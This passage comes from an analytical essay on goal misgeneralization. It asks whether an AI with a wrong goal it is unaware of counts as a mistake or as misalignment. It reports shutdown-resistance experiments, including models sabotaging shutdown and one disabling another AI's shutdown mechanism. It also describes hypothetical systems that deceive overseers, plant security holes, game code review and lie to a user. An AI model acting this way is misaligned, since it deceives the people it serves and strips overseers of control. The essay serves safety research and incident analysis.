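A staged deployment could also supply useful data without supervision. In *CoinRun*, an agent that kept learning in the test levels, without information about reward there, came to pursue the coin. But it had to see those levels first, so this remedy too depends on the unfamiliar situation arising while the stakes are still low.

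### Shields against specified harms

A shield checks an action before the system carries it out. It works whatever the system knows or wants, as long as someone has specified the harm. At the valve robot's plant, an interlock that kept a valve shut whenever the pressure was too high would have prevented the tank from bursting, even with the outdated diagram. An interlock could also have stopped DeepMind's power-grid agent from overloading the line.

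Alice's restaurant booker shows the limits of a shield. Suppose its developers add one before the pandemic, with rules that block any booking that costs too much, clashes with her calendar or is at a restaurant that has failed a hygiene inspection. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a meeting with Bob, and the booker chooses a small Thai restaurant. The shield allows the booking because the meal is cheap, her calendar is free and the kitchen is clean, and Alice catches the virus at the restaurant.

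The developers then add a rule against indoor meals during a pandemic, which prevents that harm from happening again. Later Alice breaks her leg, and the booker reserves a table on a roof terrace up three flights of stairs, which satisfies all four rules. The developers can add a fifth rule, but each rule stops only a harm that somebody has thought of, and the booker's goal is still to book restaurants.

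A shield has the same gaps when it guards a system with the right goal, but they matter less. An assistant that was trying to do what Alice wanted would take account of her leg as soon as it heard about it, without needing a new rule. Its shield would only have to catch occasional errors, whereas the booker's shield has to cover everything Alice cares about that a restaurant booking could damage.

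The developers could replace the rules with a second AI model that judges whether Alice would want each booking. This would cover harms that nobody had listed. But the second model also has to learn what Alice wants, and if it learned only from her bookings before the pandemic, it might approve restaurants for the same reason the booker chooses them. The second model would help more if it were trained on data from elsewhere or could ask Alice.

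Checking actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up. A shield that checked each action separately would have let the agent in the grid world keep chopping down trees. It would have needed a limit on the total, which the designers could have set only if they had realized that the forest was at risk. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of AI agents based on language models, finds a similar gap in the evidence on process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a system's work. The evidence comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where a checker can often judge a step without considering the others. It does not show that these models can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions.

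### Keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings

A system that never controls a chemical plant cannot burst its tanks, whether through a false belief, a missing skill or a wrong goal. Withholding control therefore also limits the damage from a wrong goal the system is unaware of, but it does not correct the goal.

To apply this restriction, a developer has to know in advance where the stakes are extreme. This may be easy for a narrow system, but stakes can change after deployment, as they did when booking a restaurant began to carry a risk of infection. A capable system can also reach high-stakes systems while doing an ordinary job. The hypothetical coding assistant whose goal was to get people to click "merge" was only writing software, but it had internet access and the skill to break into financial systems. The restriction on such a system has to cover what it can reach as well as its assigned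 job.

### Defences built for an adversary

Only one of DeepMind's four remedies for mistakes, staged deployment with varied tests, leads to correcting the goal, and only if the developer then retrains the model. Shields and restricted settings contain some of the damage. Greater capability does not reliably help and can make a wrong goal more dangerous. A developer who treated goal misgeneralization without awareness as an ordinary mistake would have some useful tools, but would also need the varied training and retraining that DeepMind's plan places under misalignment.

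Some defences that assume an adversary would not help with a system that really is unaware. Shah and colleagues describe techniques against deception that rely on the model "knowing" that its behaviour is bad. In a debate between two copies of a model, for example, if one copy knows that it is acting against its developers' wishes, the other probably knows too and can reveal it. Two copies of the valve robot could not do this, because neither represents those wishes. Informed oversight could still catch the robot's errors.

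Access controls and robust shields are useful against any system that searches well for ways to reach a goal, including one that is unaware that anyone objects. If a shield blocks the restaurant the booker would have chosen, the booker will look for another one that passes. The more options it can examine, the more likely it is to find a gap in the rules, whereas an ordinary error hits a gap only by chance. Engineers who test a shield only against random errors may therefore overestimate how well it will contain an unaware system with a wrong goal. They would do better to test it as they would against a deliberate attacker.

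An unaware system thus needs defences that work even if it is good at finding loopholes, but it does not yet need defences against deliberate concealment. Developers should have defences against concealment ready before they make the system more capable, since the improvement that lets it work out what they want may also give it a reason to hide its goal.

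## How much harm an unaware wrong goal could do

The more damage unaware wrong goals could do, the more effort developers should put into defending against them. In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues judge that severe harm from AI mistakes is "significantly less likely" than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of scope largely for that reason. Their argument is about ordinary mistakes, and only part of it applies to unaware goal misgeneralization, even if that is a kind of mistake.

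### Why severe mistakes seem unlikely

The argument has five main steps:

1. Mistakes involve no adversary, so standard safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.
2. Safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
3. Where attacks are plausible, people build defences against deliberate action, and these should also stop accidents.
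4. Where accidents are the main worry, as in industry, precautions already exist, and people can extend them to AI.
5. There are few settings in which a small number of non-adversarial actions could cause severe harm, and developers can keep AI out of them.

Shah and colleagues concede that human mistakes rarely cause severe harm partly because their definition of severe harm is so demanding. They set no exact threshold, but they exclude harms that happen regularly, so a self-driving car crash would not count, and presumably neither would one burst tank at a chemical plant. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly would count, and they leave it to society to judge the cases in between.

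They also name two settings in which a mistake could more plausibly cause severe harm. One is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without realizing what it could do. Their example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Scientists have warned about it, but without that warning an AI system might have developed it without recognizing the danger. The other is any setting with extreme stakes and strong competitive pressure, such as military use, because rivals may deploy AI despite the risks. The leaders of the US and China have affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but competition could make similar restrictions hard to maintain elsewhere.

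The argument is fairly convincing for ordinary mistakes. A model that takes a joke about glue seriously or an agent that overloads one power line is unlikely to endanger humanity.

The case for expecting little harm is weaker for a wrong goal. The valve robot has permission to open valves, so defences that keep attackers out of the plant would not stop it. Defences that treat the model as an untrusted insider might, but DeepMind plans those for misalignment. If a developer classed the robot's failure as a mistake and left those defences out because mistakes are rarely severe, the developer would remove one of the reasons to expect little harm.

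The claim about a "small number" of actions is also less reassuring, because a goal can steer thousands of them. Suppose a research system is meant to find safe pesticides but has learned to look for the most toxic compounds. A system with the right goal might find a dangerous compound by accident, but this one would keep searching for them and would probably find more as its chemistry improved.

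### One goal in many copies

Human mistakes are mostly isolated, whereas every copy of a model has the same learned goal. Suppose 100 chemical plants each have a human operator with a 1% chance of bursting a tank in a given month. On average, one tank bursts per month, and if the operators err independently, the chance that ten or more burst in the same month is less than one in ten million.

Now suppose that copies of the valve robot run all 100 plants, and that in 1% of months something triggers their wrong goal everywhere at once and all 100 tanks burst. The average is still one burst tank per month, but emergency services that could deal with one might not cope with a hundred. The shared goal therefore makes severe harm more likely without raising the average number of accidents.

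The failures happen at the same time only if they share a trigger. An operator with an outdated diagram would affect one plant, but a manufacturer could send the same wrong diagram to every plant. Human operators might also receive the wrong diagram, but some would probably stop when the warnings began, and they could alert the others.

A shared goal can also make failures easier to correct. If the robot fails at one plant first, its developers learn something about every other copy and can retrain them all at once, whereas human operators would each need separate instruction. Shared goals are therefore most dangerous when many copies encounter the trigger at the same time, or when the first failure is irreversible.

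### Tree Gridworld

Both conditions arose in the tree-chopping experiment, Tree Gridworld. Shah and colleagues ran one learning agent in 256 copies of a small grid world, and each copy fetched the latest version of the agent's policy every 128 steps. A world could hold up to ten trees. When it held *n* trees, fewer than ten, the chance of a new one appearing at each step was

r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

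where r_min, the minimum regrowth rate, was one in a million. The formula gives about a 29% chance with nine trees standing, 17% with three and 9% with one. With none left, only the minimum applies. The average wait for a new tree is therefore about 12 steps when one tree is standing and a million steps when none is, so most of the damage comes from chopping the last tree.

The team tracked the agent's "affinity" for trees, a score where 0 roughly matches random behaviour and 1 matches an agent that always goes for the nearest gain. When the agent wiped out most of its forests, it still had a clear affinity for the last few trees.

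That affinity later fell to nearly zero, and the forests recovered. The agent eventually learned to chop trees only when there were seven or more.

This recovery depended on the one-in-a-million chance of regrowth, which the designers had chosen. If all 256 forests were gone, a tree would still appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, which gave the agent something to learn from. In the variant with r_min set to zero, no tree could return once all were gone.

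The experiment is a less clear example of a wrong goal. An agent that wanted as many trees as possible over the long run, but had never seen a forest run out, might have behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues say only that one "can view" the result as goal misgeneralization. Either way, the agent caused irreversible damage in many copies of its world, and it almost certainly had no representation of its designers' wishes, because it was a small network that saw only the grid.

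### What the 2022 hypotheticals require the system to know

Nobody in the grid world could intervene, but Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper also includes three hypotheticals in which far more capable systems operate among people who could. Shah and colleagues use these to argue that goal misgeneralization could lead to catastrophe. The hypotheticals differ in how much they depend on what the system knows.

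The most abstract case is a deceptive system that behaves well in training because it knows that people may shut it down. Its harm depends entirely on this knowledge, because without it the system would pursue its goal openly whenever it had the chance in training, and its trainers would probably notice.

In the pandemic story, the assistant can do harm by booking the restaurant and by lying about vaccines. It can make the booking without knowing what anyone wants, but to tell the lie it has to know that Alice objects, though not that its developers do. In Shah and colleagues' dialogue, Alice turns down the first offer and asks for a video call, and she gives in only after the assistant tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. An assistant that didn't understand her objection would probably have failed to persuade her.

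Alice's refusal protects her only if the assistant asks before it books. If the same assistant made bookings automatically for millions of people, it could spread a disease widely before anyone traced the infections to it. Shah and colleagues also describe a possible cascade in which something that stayed fixed throughout training changes and a few AI systems may fail, which changes the world further and causes others to fail. None of these systems would need to know that its goal was unwanted. However, DeepMind might class a cascade across many systems as a structural risk.

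The coding system that wants people to click "merge" needs awareness for only part of its plan. To steal money and bribe people, it only needs to understand that money can buy clicks. Its knowledge of its overseers explains why it waits until it is confident that they won't notice. An unaware version could attempt the same theft, but it would have no reason to time it carefully or hide it, so banks and developers would be more likely to stop it early. It is also hard to imagine a system that can secretly break into financial networks but can't work out that people would object.

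In all three stories, knowledge makes the harm worse mainly by helping the system get past the people who would otherwise stop it. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures of goal misgeneralization to occur when a model actively tricks people, and their examples fit this. This supports the strict reading's claim that unaware systems are less dangerous. But being unaware makes a system little safer where harm is fast or irreversible, or where nobody is watching.

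### How a wrong goal could lead to deception

A system that is unaware now may become aware later. In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues an unwanted long-term goal by disempowering people. They illustrate it with another coding system. Programmers review its work, and it receives a reward based on how many of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program) people deploy.

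The system learns the goal of getting pull requests deployed rather than writing good code. It writes efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Its developers come to trust it, so they give it more permissions and less oversight. It then deploys a change containing a security hole, which later lets it deploy code without any oversight.

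Shah and colleagues say that three factors are required to produce such a system:

- **Specification gaming.** The reward counts every deployed pull request, including those with subtle faults. Training can also reinforce useful habits such as acquiring resources and hiding bad behaviour.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** Writing good code and getting pull requests deployed are both consistent with the rewards in training, so the system could learn either goal.
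- **Capability improvement.** The system learns a detailed model of the world and can plan with it while it is running. It can then pursue its goal in unfamiliar situations and work out that it pays to appear aligned.

Once a system with an unwanted goal realizes that its designers didn't intend that goal, it has an incentive to deceive them. Before then, the coding system could resemble the one in Dragan's talk, which thinks people simply want many code changes deployed. So an unaware wrong goal may be an early stage of the risk that DeepMind fears most. The strict criterion would leave this stage outside DeepMind's main plan, even though developers would have a better chance of finding the goal while the system is not yet hiding its behaviour.

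Some deceptive systems may never pass through an unaware stage. A language model may learn from its initial training text what developers usually want, and only later acquire a conflicting goal. The model could then recognize the conflict from the start.

### Whether wrong goals become long-term

Shah and colleagues think that models are very likely to develop planning ability as they improve, and that specification gaming is common and hard to avoid. The part of this path they are least certain about is whether goal misgeneralization will produce undesirable long-term goals. They rate this from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and the context in which people use it. In 2025 they knew of examples of goal misgeneralization, but none that had produced a long-term goal.

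They suggest it could happen because a model may come to represent its goal in broad, high-level terms, and such goals could extend to longer timescales. A system with the goal "pull requests deployed" might apply it to next year's pull requests as readily as to today's.

Rohin Shah, the lead author of both papers, has since explained why he doesn't expect this by default, in a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast (transcribed in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*). Speaking for himself and not for Google, Shah said that developers will probably train models by reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. He would expect a model that learns to cheat in such training to look for ways to score well within that period, whereas taking over the world would make sense only for a much longer-term goal. He knows of no argument that rules out the jump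 from short to long timescales, so he considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely.

Shah was mainly discussing models that developers accidentally reward for deception, but his argument also applies to goals that misgeneralize from correct rewards. If he is right, most unaware wrong goals will never develop into deceptive alignment, because some will remain short-term and others will belong to systems that never work out what their developers want. Awareness seems the easier condition to meet, since current language models can often tell what people would object to.

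Pursuing short-term goals can still do lasting damage. "Chop trees as fast as possible" is a very short-term goal, but in the variant without regrowth, the agent pursuing it destroyed the forests permanently. Shah's argument suggests that a planned takeover is less likely, but it doesn't address harm that builds up while a system pursues an immediate goal.

A low probability doesn't justify leaving these cases out either. In the same interview, Shah said that the arguments for catastrophic misalignment make it plausible enough to justify significant effort to prevent it. If plausibility is enough to justify work on deceptive alignment, it should also justify some work on the unaware goals that could lead to it. It is hard to judge how much, because the 2022 paper did not settle how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

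### Research plans, safety cases and incident reports

DeepMind lists goal misgeneralization as a source of misalignment, so it has not excluded the unaware cases from its plans. But a developer who adopted both the strict criterion and DeepMind's scope would exclude them, and would then have less reason to pursue robust training.

The developer's safety cases would change too. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds for alignment, and relabelling unaware goals would make little difference to three of them:

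| Kind of safety case | What the developer argues | Would relabelling an unaware wrong goal weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause severe harm even if it tried | No |
| Supervision | Developers would notice harmful outputs and correct the problem in time | No |
| Understanding | Analysis of the model shows that it produces only safe outputs | No |
| Incentives | Training gave the system the intended goal, so it should not be misaligned | Yes |

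A developer who argues from incentives currently has to show that training covered enough situations to rule out a wrong goal. Under the strict criterion, a system with a wrong goal would not count as misaligned if it was unaware of the conflict. The developer could then truthfully conclude that the system was "not misaligned" without showing that it had the right goal.

DeepMind's later documents keep the same broad scope. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets out its rules for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. It covers misuse, misalignment and the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0, from September 2025, covered the same risks, but the new version merges misalignment and AI research into a single domain. It has no domain for mistakes, although Google says that its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside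 the framework and that it continues to look for new domains.

Version 3.1 lowers the bar for some harms by introducing "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe, including a level for misalignment. A model reaches that level when it can understand its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This threshold depends on what a model can do, so a capable system could reach it without knowing that its goal was wrong. The valve robot and the tree-chopping agent would not reach it.

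Shah and colleagues argued in 2025 that mistakes seldom cause severe harm, and acknowledged that this was partly because the bar was so high. The lower bar of significant harm also makes their case for leaving out mistakes much weaker.

The label could also affect what a developer learns from accidents. Under the framework, Google may update its risk assessments and safety cases after incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains". An accident caused by an unaware wrong goal would fall within those domains if investigators recorded it as misalignment, but the framework has no explicit provision for revising a safety case after an accident recorded as a mistake.

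Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's safety team, which used to favour more conceptual approaches to alignment, now works closely with the Gemini teams on aligning current models. They still call the 2025 paper the best place to read their overall vision, and they announce no new work on mistakes. They also describe "model forensics", which investigates whether malign intent caused a model's suspicious behaviour. In one case, a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself was responding to ambiguous instructions. Another tool looks more broadly for the root cause of misbehaviour, which could be a wrong goal. That broader search matters for a system like the valve robot, which had no malign intent and would have copied the same operator however clear its instructions were.

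## Whether anyone can tell what the system knew

Under the strict criterion, accident investigators have to find out what the system knew at the time. This is easy for the valve robot, because a small network that observes only valves and an operator cannot form an idea of its developers. It is much harder for a large language model, which has read a great deal about what people want. The model might represent its own goal and its developers' wishes without representing the conflict between them. Investigators can look inside the network, question the model, or change its instructions and watch what it does.

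### Goals and plans inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Mini and colleagues analysed about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, correctly predicted whether the agent would reach it 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by, so the team describes it as having several goals that depend on the context.

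About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, each roughly a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values mark the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, the team replaced their values with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

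The team could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching spot in the maze. The edit worked less well for spots far from the path to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways the team did not find.

These results are good evidence of what the agent pursues, but they do not show that it knew what its developers wanted. The network tracks the cheese, the intended goal, and still sometimes runs to the corner instead. But a network can represent cheese without representing that anyone wants it found. The CoinRun agent in Trinh and colleagues' experiments apparently did not represent the coin. If representing the intended object counted as awareness, the maze agent would be aware and the CoinRun agent would not, although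 neither plausibly had any notion of developers.

Researchers can sometimes read a system's plans as well as its goals. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes predicted this far better from the agent's activations than from the board alone. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

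Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent acts on these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added values to the agent's activations to make it plan the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, this worked 90–99% of the time for the agent's own path and 56–81% for the path of a box. Random edits of similar size worked 4–34% of the time. In suspected goal misgeneralization, the same method might show whether an agent is heading for the corner or has got lost on its way to the cheese.

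Similar work on language models has given less clear results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to find its way across small grids. They used a probe to decode the model's internal map of each grid, then checked its wrong moves against that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from false beliefs about the grid, not from pursuing a different goal.

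Some of those matches would occur by chance, since the model could move in only four directions. Overall, its moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, so the map only roughly captures how the model represented the grid. Editing a single layer did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

The same experiments may have shown a wrong goal on a small scale. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its instructions named a different target, but nobody tested whether it registered that the key was a distraction from what the user wanted.

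None of these studies looked for a representation of what developers or users wanted. To find one, researchers would need examples in which people's wishes vary while the system's goal stays the same. For example, they could give Alice's restaurant booker thousands of messages, some from people who want to eat out and some from people who would rather stay home, and train a probe to predict the sender's preference. To show that the booker represents a conflict, they would also need a signal that appears when it books against someone's wishes but not when a booking falls through.

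### Asking the model

A language model can also answer questions about itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways and found that the models could often describe this behaviour without being trained to do so. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments with open models. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word without saying it first.

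They then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and measured how often the answers showed awareness of the trained behaviour. Even when they trained only a very small add-on to a single layer, the answers showed awareness 100% of the time for risky choices and 85% of the time for insecure code. In the word game, the rate was 66% for one secret word and 56% for another.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that they could reproduce these answers by adding a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, to an unmodified model's activations. They had trained some of these vectors only to produce the behaviour, but a model steered towards risky gambles would also say that it liked risk. This suggests that the behaviour and the model's description of it may share a cause, so the model need not have inferred the description from its own choices. The vectors were specific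 to one task. When the team applied a vector for risky choices to questions about insecure code, or the reverse, only 10–22% of the answers showed self-awareness. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" for particular contexts, without any unified awareness of themselves.

There is some evidence that models have better access to their own behaviour than outsiders do. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But these models were trained to predict themselves, and a developer investigating an accident may not have given its model that training.

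These experiments mostly test whether a model can report what it does or what it tends to pursue, not whether it knows that somebody objects. The researchers deliberately trained the models to prefer risk, so the models had no hidden conflict to report. An investigator would have to ask separately what the developers wanted and whether the model's behaviour departed from it. Even a correct answer would not show that the model knew this while it was acting, because it might have worked it out only when asked.

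An admission is also more informative than a denial, because a system that is unaware that its goal is wrong will honestly deny any conflict, and a deceptive system has a reason to give the same answer. Bozoukov and colleagues worry that self-awareness could help models hide their abilities during tests. If so, denials may be least informative when they come from the systems that know most about their own goals.

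### Spelling out what the user wants

Investigators can avoid relying on a model's own account by giving it clearer instructions and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) used this method to re-examine Palisade Research's finding that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems.

In DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to receive each problem and submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it was told that the next request would shut down its machine, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The team ran 1,000 episodes in each condition and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately made the next request.

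| What the team told the model or changed | Episodes in which it complied |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

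OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs with each of the last three set-ups.

Such a change suggests misunderstanding for the same reason that Alice's explanation helped the assistant that misread her message. Someone who wants to follow instructions but does not know which one matters most will act differently once that is clear. A system that wanted to keep running for its own sake would learn only that people wanted it to stop, which would give it no reason of its own to comply.

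Compliance with a clear instruction suggests that a model had merely misunderstood, but how strongly depends on how often a model with a wrong goal would also comply. Suppose a model that had misunderstood would comply 95% of the time, and a model with a wrong goal 30% of the time. Compliance then favours misunderstanding by about three to one. But if training had taught the model with the wrong goal to obey explicit orders 90% of the time, compliance would be almost no evidence either way.

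A commenter on DeepMind's post made a similar objection. He thought the model may have recognized that avoiding shutdown was useful for its task, but gave explicit instructions priority once it had them. Developers could then suppress this behaviour with an instruction and still face the same reasoning in other situations. Another commenter replied that the model was only trying to finish its assigned task, so the experiment was not evidence of a general drive to survive. Both accounts fit the results in the table, and DeepMind does not claim to have ruled out self-preservation.

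Other results make it harder to attribute all shutdown resistance to ambiguity. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade tried a series of increasingly firm instructions, the last of which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than DeepMind's own wording. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance by xAI's Grok 4 rose slightly, from 93% of the time to 97%, when Palisade used stricter wording.

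*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. How often models resisted depended on the clarity, emphasis and position of the shutdown instruction. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than in the user's message. If moving an instruction can change a model's behaviour, an improvement after rewording may not show that the model now understands it.

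Experiments on whether models would protect other AI systems from shutdown also give reason for caution. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming for self-preservation once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz said their prompts had no such language. In 99.7% of trials in their tests, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI system with which it had a good history. Emphasis on the goal can't explain that result, but it doesn't show what the model thought its users wanted.

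Giving a system clearer instructions tells us more about its goal than about its awareness. We learn what the system does once it has the information, but the strict criterion depends on what it represented when the harm occurred. If its behavior doesn't change, the system may understand the instruction and reject it, or it may not connect the instruction with what it is doing, as with Gopher when it asked "What's 6?"

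The shutdown experiments also differ from goal misgeneralization because the competing goal, finishing the maths problems, came from the prompt. Adding a sentence to the prompt may have much less effect on a goal that a system learned in training. Researchers could test this by training a model to pursue an unwanted goal and then telling it plainly what they want.

The DeepMind team concluded that the behaviour was more indicative of "accident risk", in which "neither the user nor the model intended the harm", than of misalignment, which it described as a model "pursuing its own agenda". An unaware system with a wrong goal fits both descriptions. The valve robot, for example, did not intend to burst the tank, but it was pursuing something other than what its developers wanted. The team did not need to resolve that overlap in the shutdown experiment, because the evidence suggested that the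 model was confused about its task.

### False beliefs about the situation

A model may also understand its instructions but be wrong about its circumstances. In 33% of the episodes where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but the reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.

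A similar case with real consequences occurred in Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests, when Claude Mythos 5 said it believed it was in a simulation. This false belief could lead a model with the right goal to do damage, but a model with a wrong goal could also hold it, so the belief does not show that the goal was right.

Investigators could repeat such a task in a sealed environment and tell the model that the targets are real. If it stopped, the false belief would probably explain most of the damage. If it continued, they would have more reason to suspect its goal, although the model might not believe them.

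### Recording the goal and the awareness separately

Developers do not have to express all of this in one word. An incident report could have one entry for whether the system had the wrong goal and another for whether it represented that its developers would object. Four simple cases show how the entries can combine:

| | The system represents that its developers would object | The system does not represent this |
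|---|---|---|
| **Wrong goal** | A coding system that wants people to click "merge" steals money to bribe them, and hides the theft from its overseers | The valve robot copies an operator with an outdated diagram and bursts a tank |
| **Right goal** | A delivery robot skids on ice and foresees that it will hit a parked car, but cannot stop | An assistant misreads "usual place" and books a restaurant when Alice meant her flat |

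The objective criterion depends only on the goal, so it counts both cases in the top row as misalignment. The strict criterion also requires awareness, so it counts both cases in the right-hand column as mistakes. The two criteria therefore classify the valve robot differently. The delivery robot is a problem for the view that awareness is sufficient for misalignment, because the robot knows that nobody wants the collision and is trying to avoid it.

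Each entry should also allow "unknown" and include the evidence behind it. For the language model that moved towards useless keys, the goal entry might be "possibly wrong", with the 75% figure as evidence, and the awareness entry would be "unknown". A single label would force the investigator to guess, and under the strict criterion the guess would be about awareness, for which the evidence is usually weaker.

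The grid doesn't fit every case. Some goals are only partly wrong, such as the goal of the agent that kept collecting shields. A system may know what its developers want without noticing that it is acting against them, so a careful report would explain what "aware" means in that case. A loan system with no goal in any useful sense fits neither row.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Investigators can also record whether a system fails in the same way each time, which does not require them to identify its goal or its knowledge. Hägele and colleagues, for example, split error into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). To test whether averaging reduces inconsistency, they collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of hard science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. However,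 averaging is impractical for many actions in the real world because they cannot be undone and repeated, as when a robot bursts a tank.

Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from the intended one

Suppose the right setting for a valve is 10, but a robot always sets it to 14. If its reward was highest at 10, the whole error of 4 units is a deviation from the training objective, and goal misgeneralization is one possible cause. If the reward was highest at 13, the flawed reward accounts for 3 of the 4 units, which points towards specification gaming.

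They expect more capable models to deviate less from the training objective, and worry that flawed objectives will then account for most of the remaining error. In a toy experiment, they trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

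This is mildly encouraging about wrong goals, but measurements on familiar tasks can miss goal misgeneralization. For example, testing a CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin in its usual place would miss it.

Consistent failure also isn't direct evidence of whether a system was aware. The valve robot fails consistently without knowing that anyone objects, and a deceptive system that does know may fail just as consistently. Even an assistant with the right goal will repeat an error if nobody corrects it. A record of consistency is therefore useful evidence about the kind of failure, but it cannot replace either entry in the grid.

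### What a simple label leaves out

The grid records what the system knew but not what its developers knew. An objection by David Krueger, who co-wrote both the Sokoban study and Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization, shows why that omission matters. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because they gain from it while others bear much of the risk. He argues that calling the result an "accident" absolves people who "should have known better", while calling it "misuse" wrongly suggests that they wanted the harm. He later clarified that he mainly objects to treating the two words as the only options.

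Listing the burst tank as a mistake in a report could excuse the developers in the same way. The valve robot did not know its guide was unreliable, but its developers may have known that some plants still used outdated diagrams and released it anyway. Investigators should therefore record separately what the developers knew or could have foreseen. Calling the failure misalignment would not solve this problem, because that word also describes the system and not the people who released it.

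Several readers disagreed with Krueger about what "accident" implies. One pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another noted that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. They also defended the need for a short label. Newcomers often assume that AI could cause a catastrophe only if somebody wanted it to, and one commenter said people can keep assuming this even after repeated explanations. *Proposal*, a post recommending the term "accident risk" for the danger from unaligned AI, offers a simple answer to people who think the danger is misuse.

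Richard Ngo takes nearly the opposite approach in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which he describes as a provocation. He suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. That would avoid some arguments over classification but also remove a quick way to tell people that a system can cause harm nobody asked for.

A simple label is easier to remember, count and explain to the public than a grid with uncertain entries. The grid also takes more work to fill in, and investigators may often have to write "unknown" under awareness. But readers can derive a label from the grid using whichever criterion they prefer, and they can't tell from the word "mistake" alone whether the system needs better information or a different goal.
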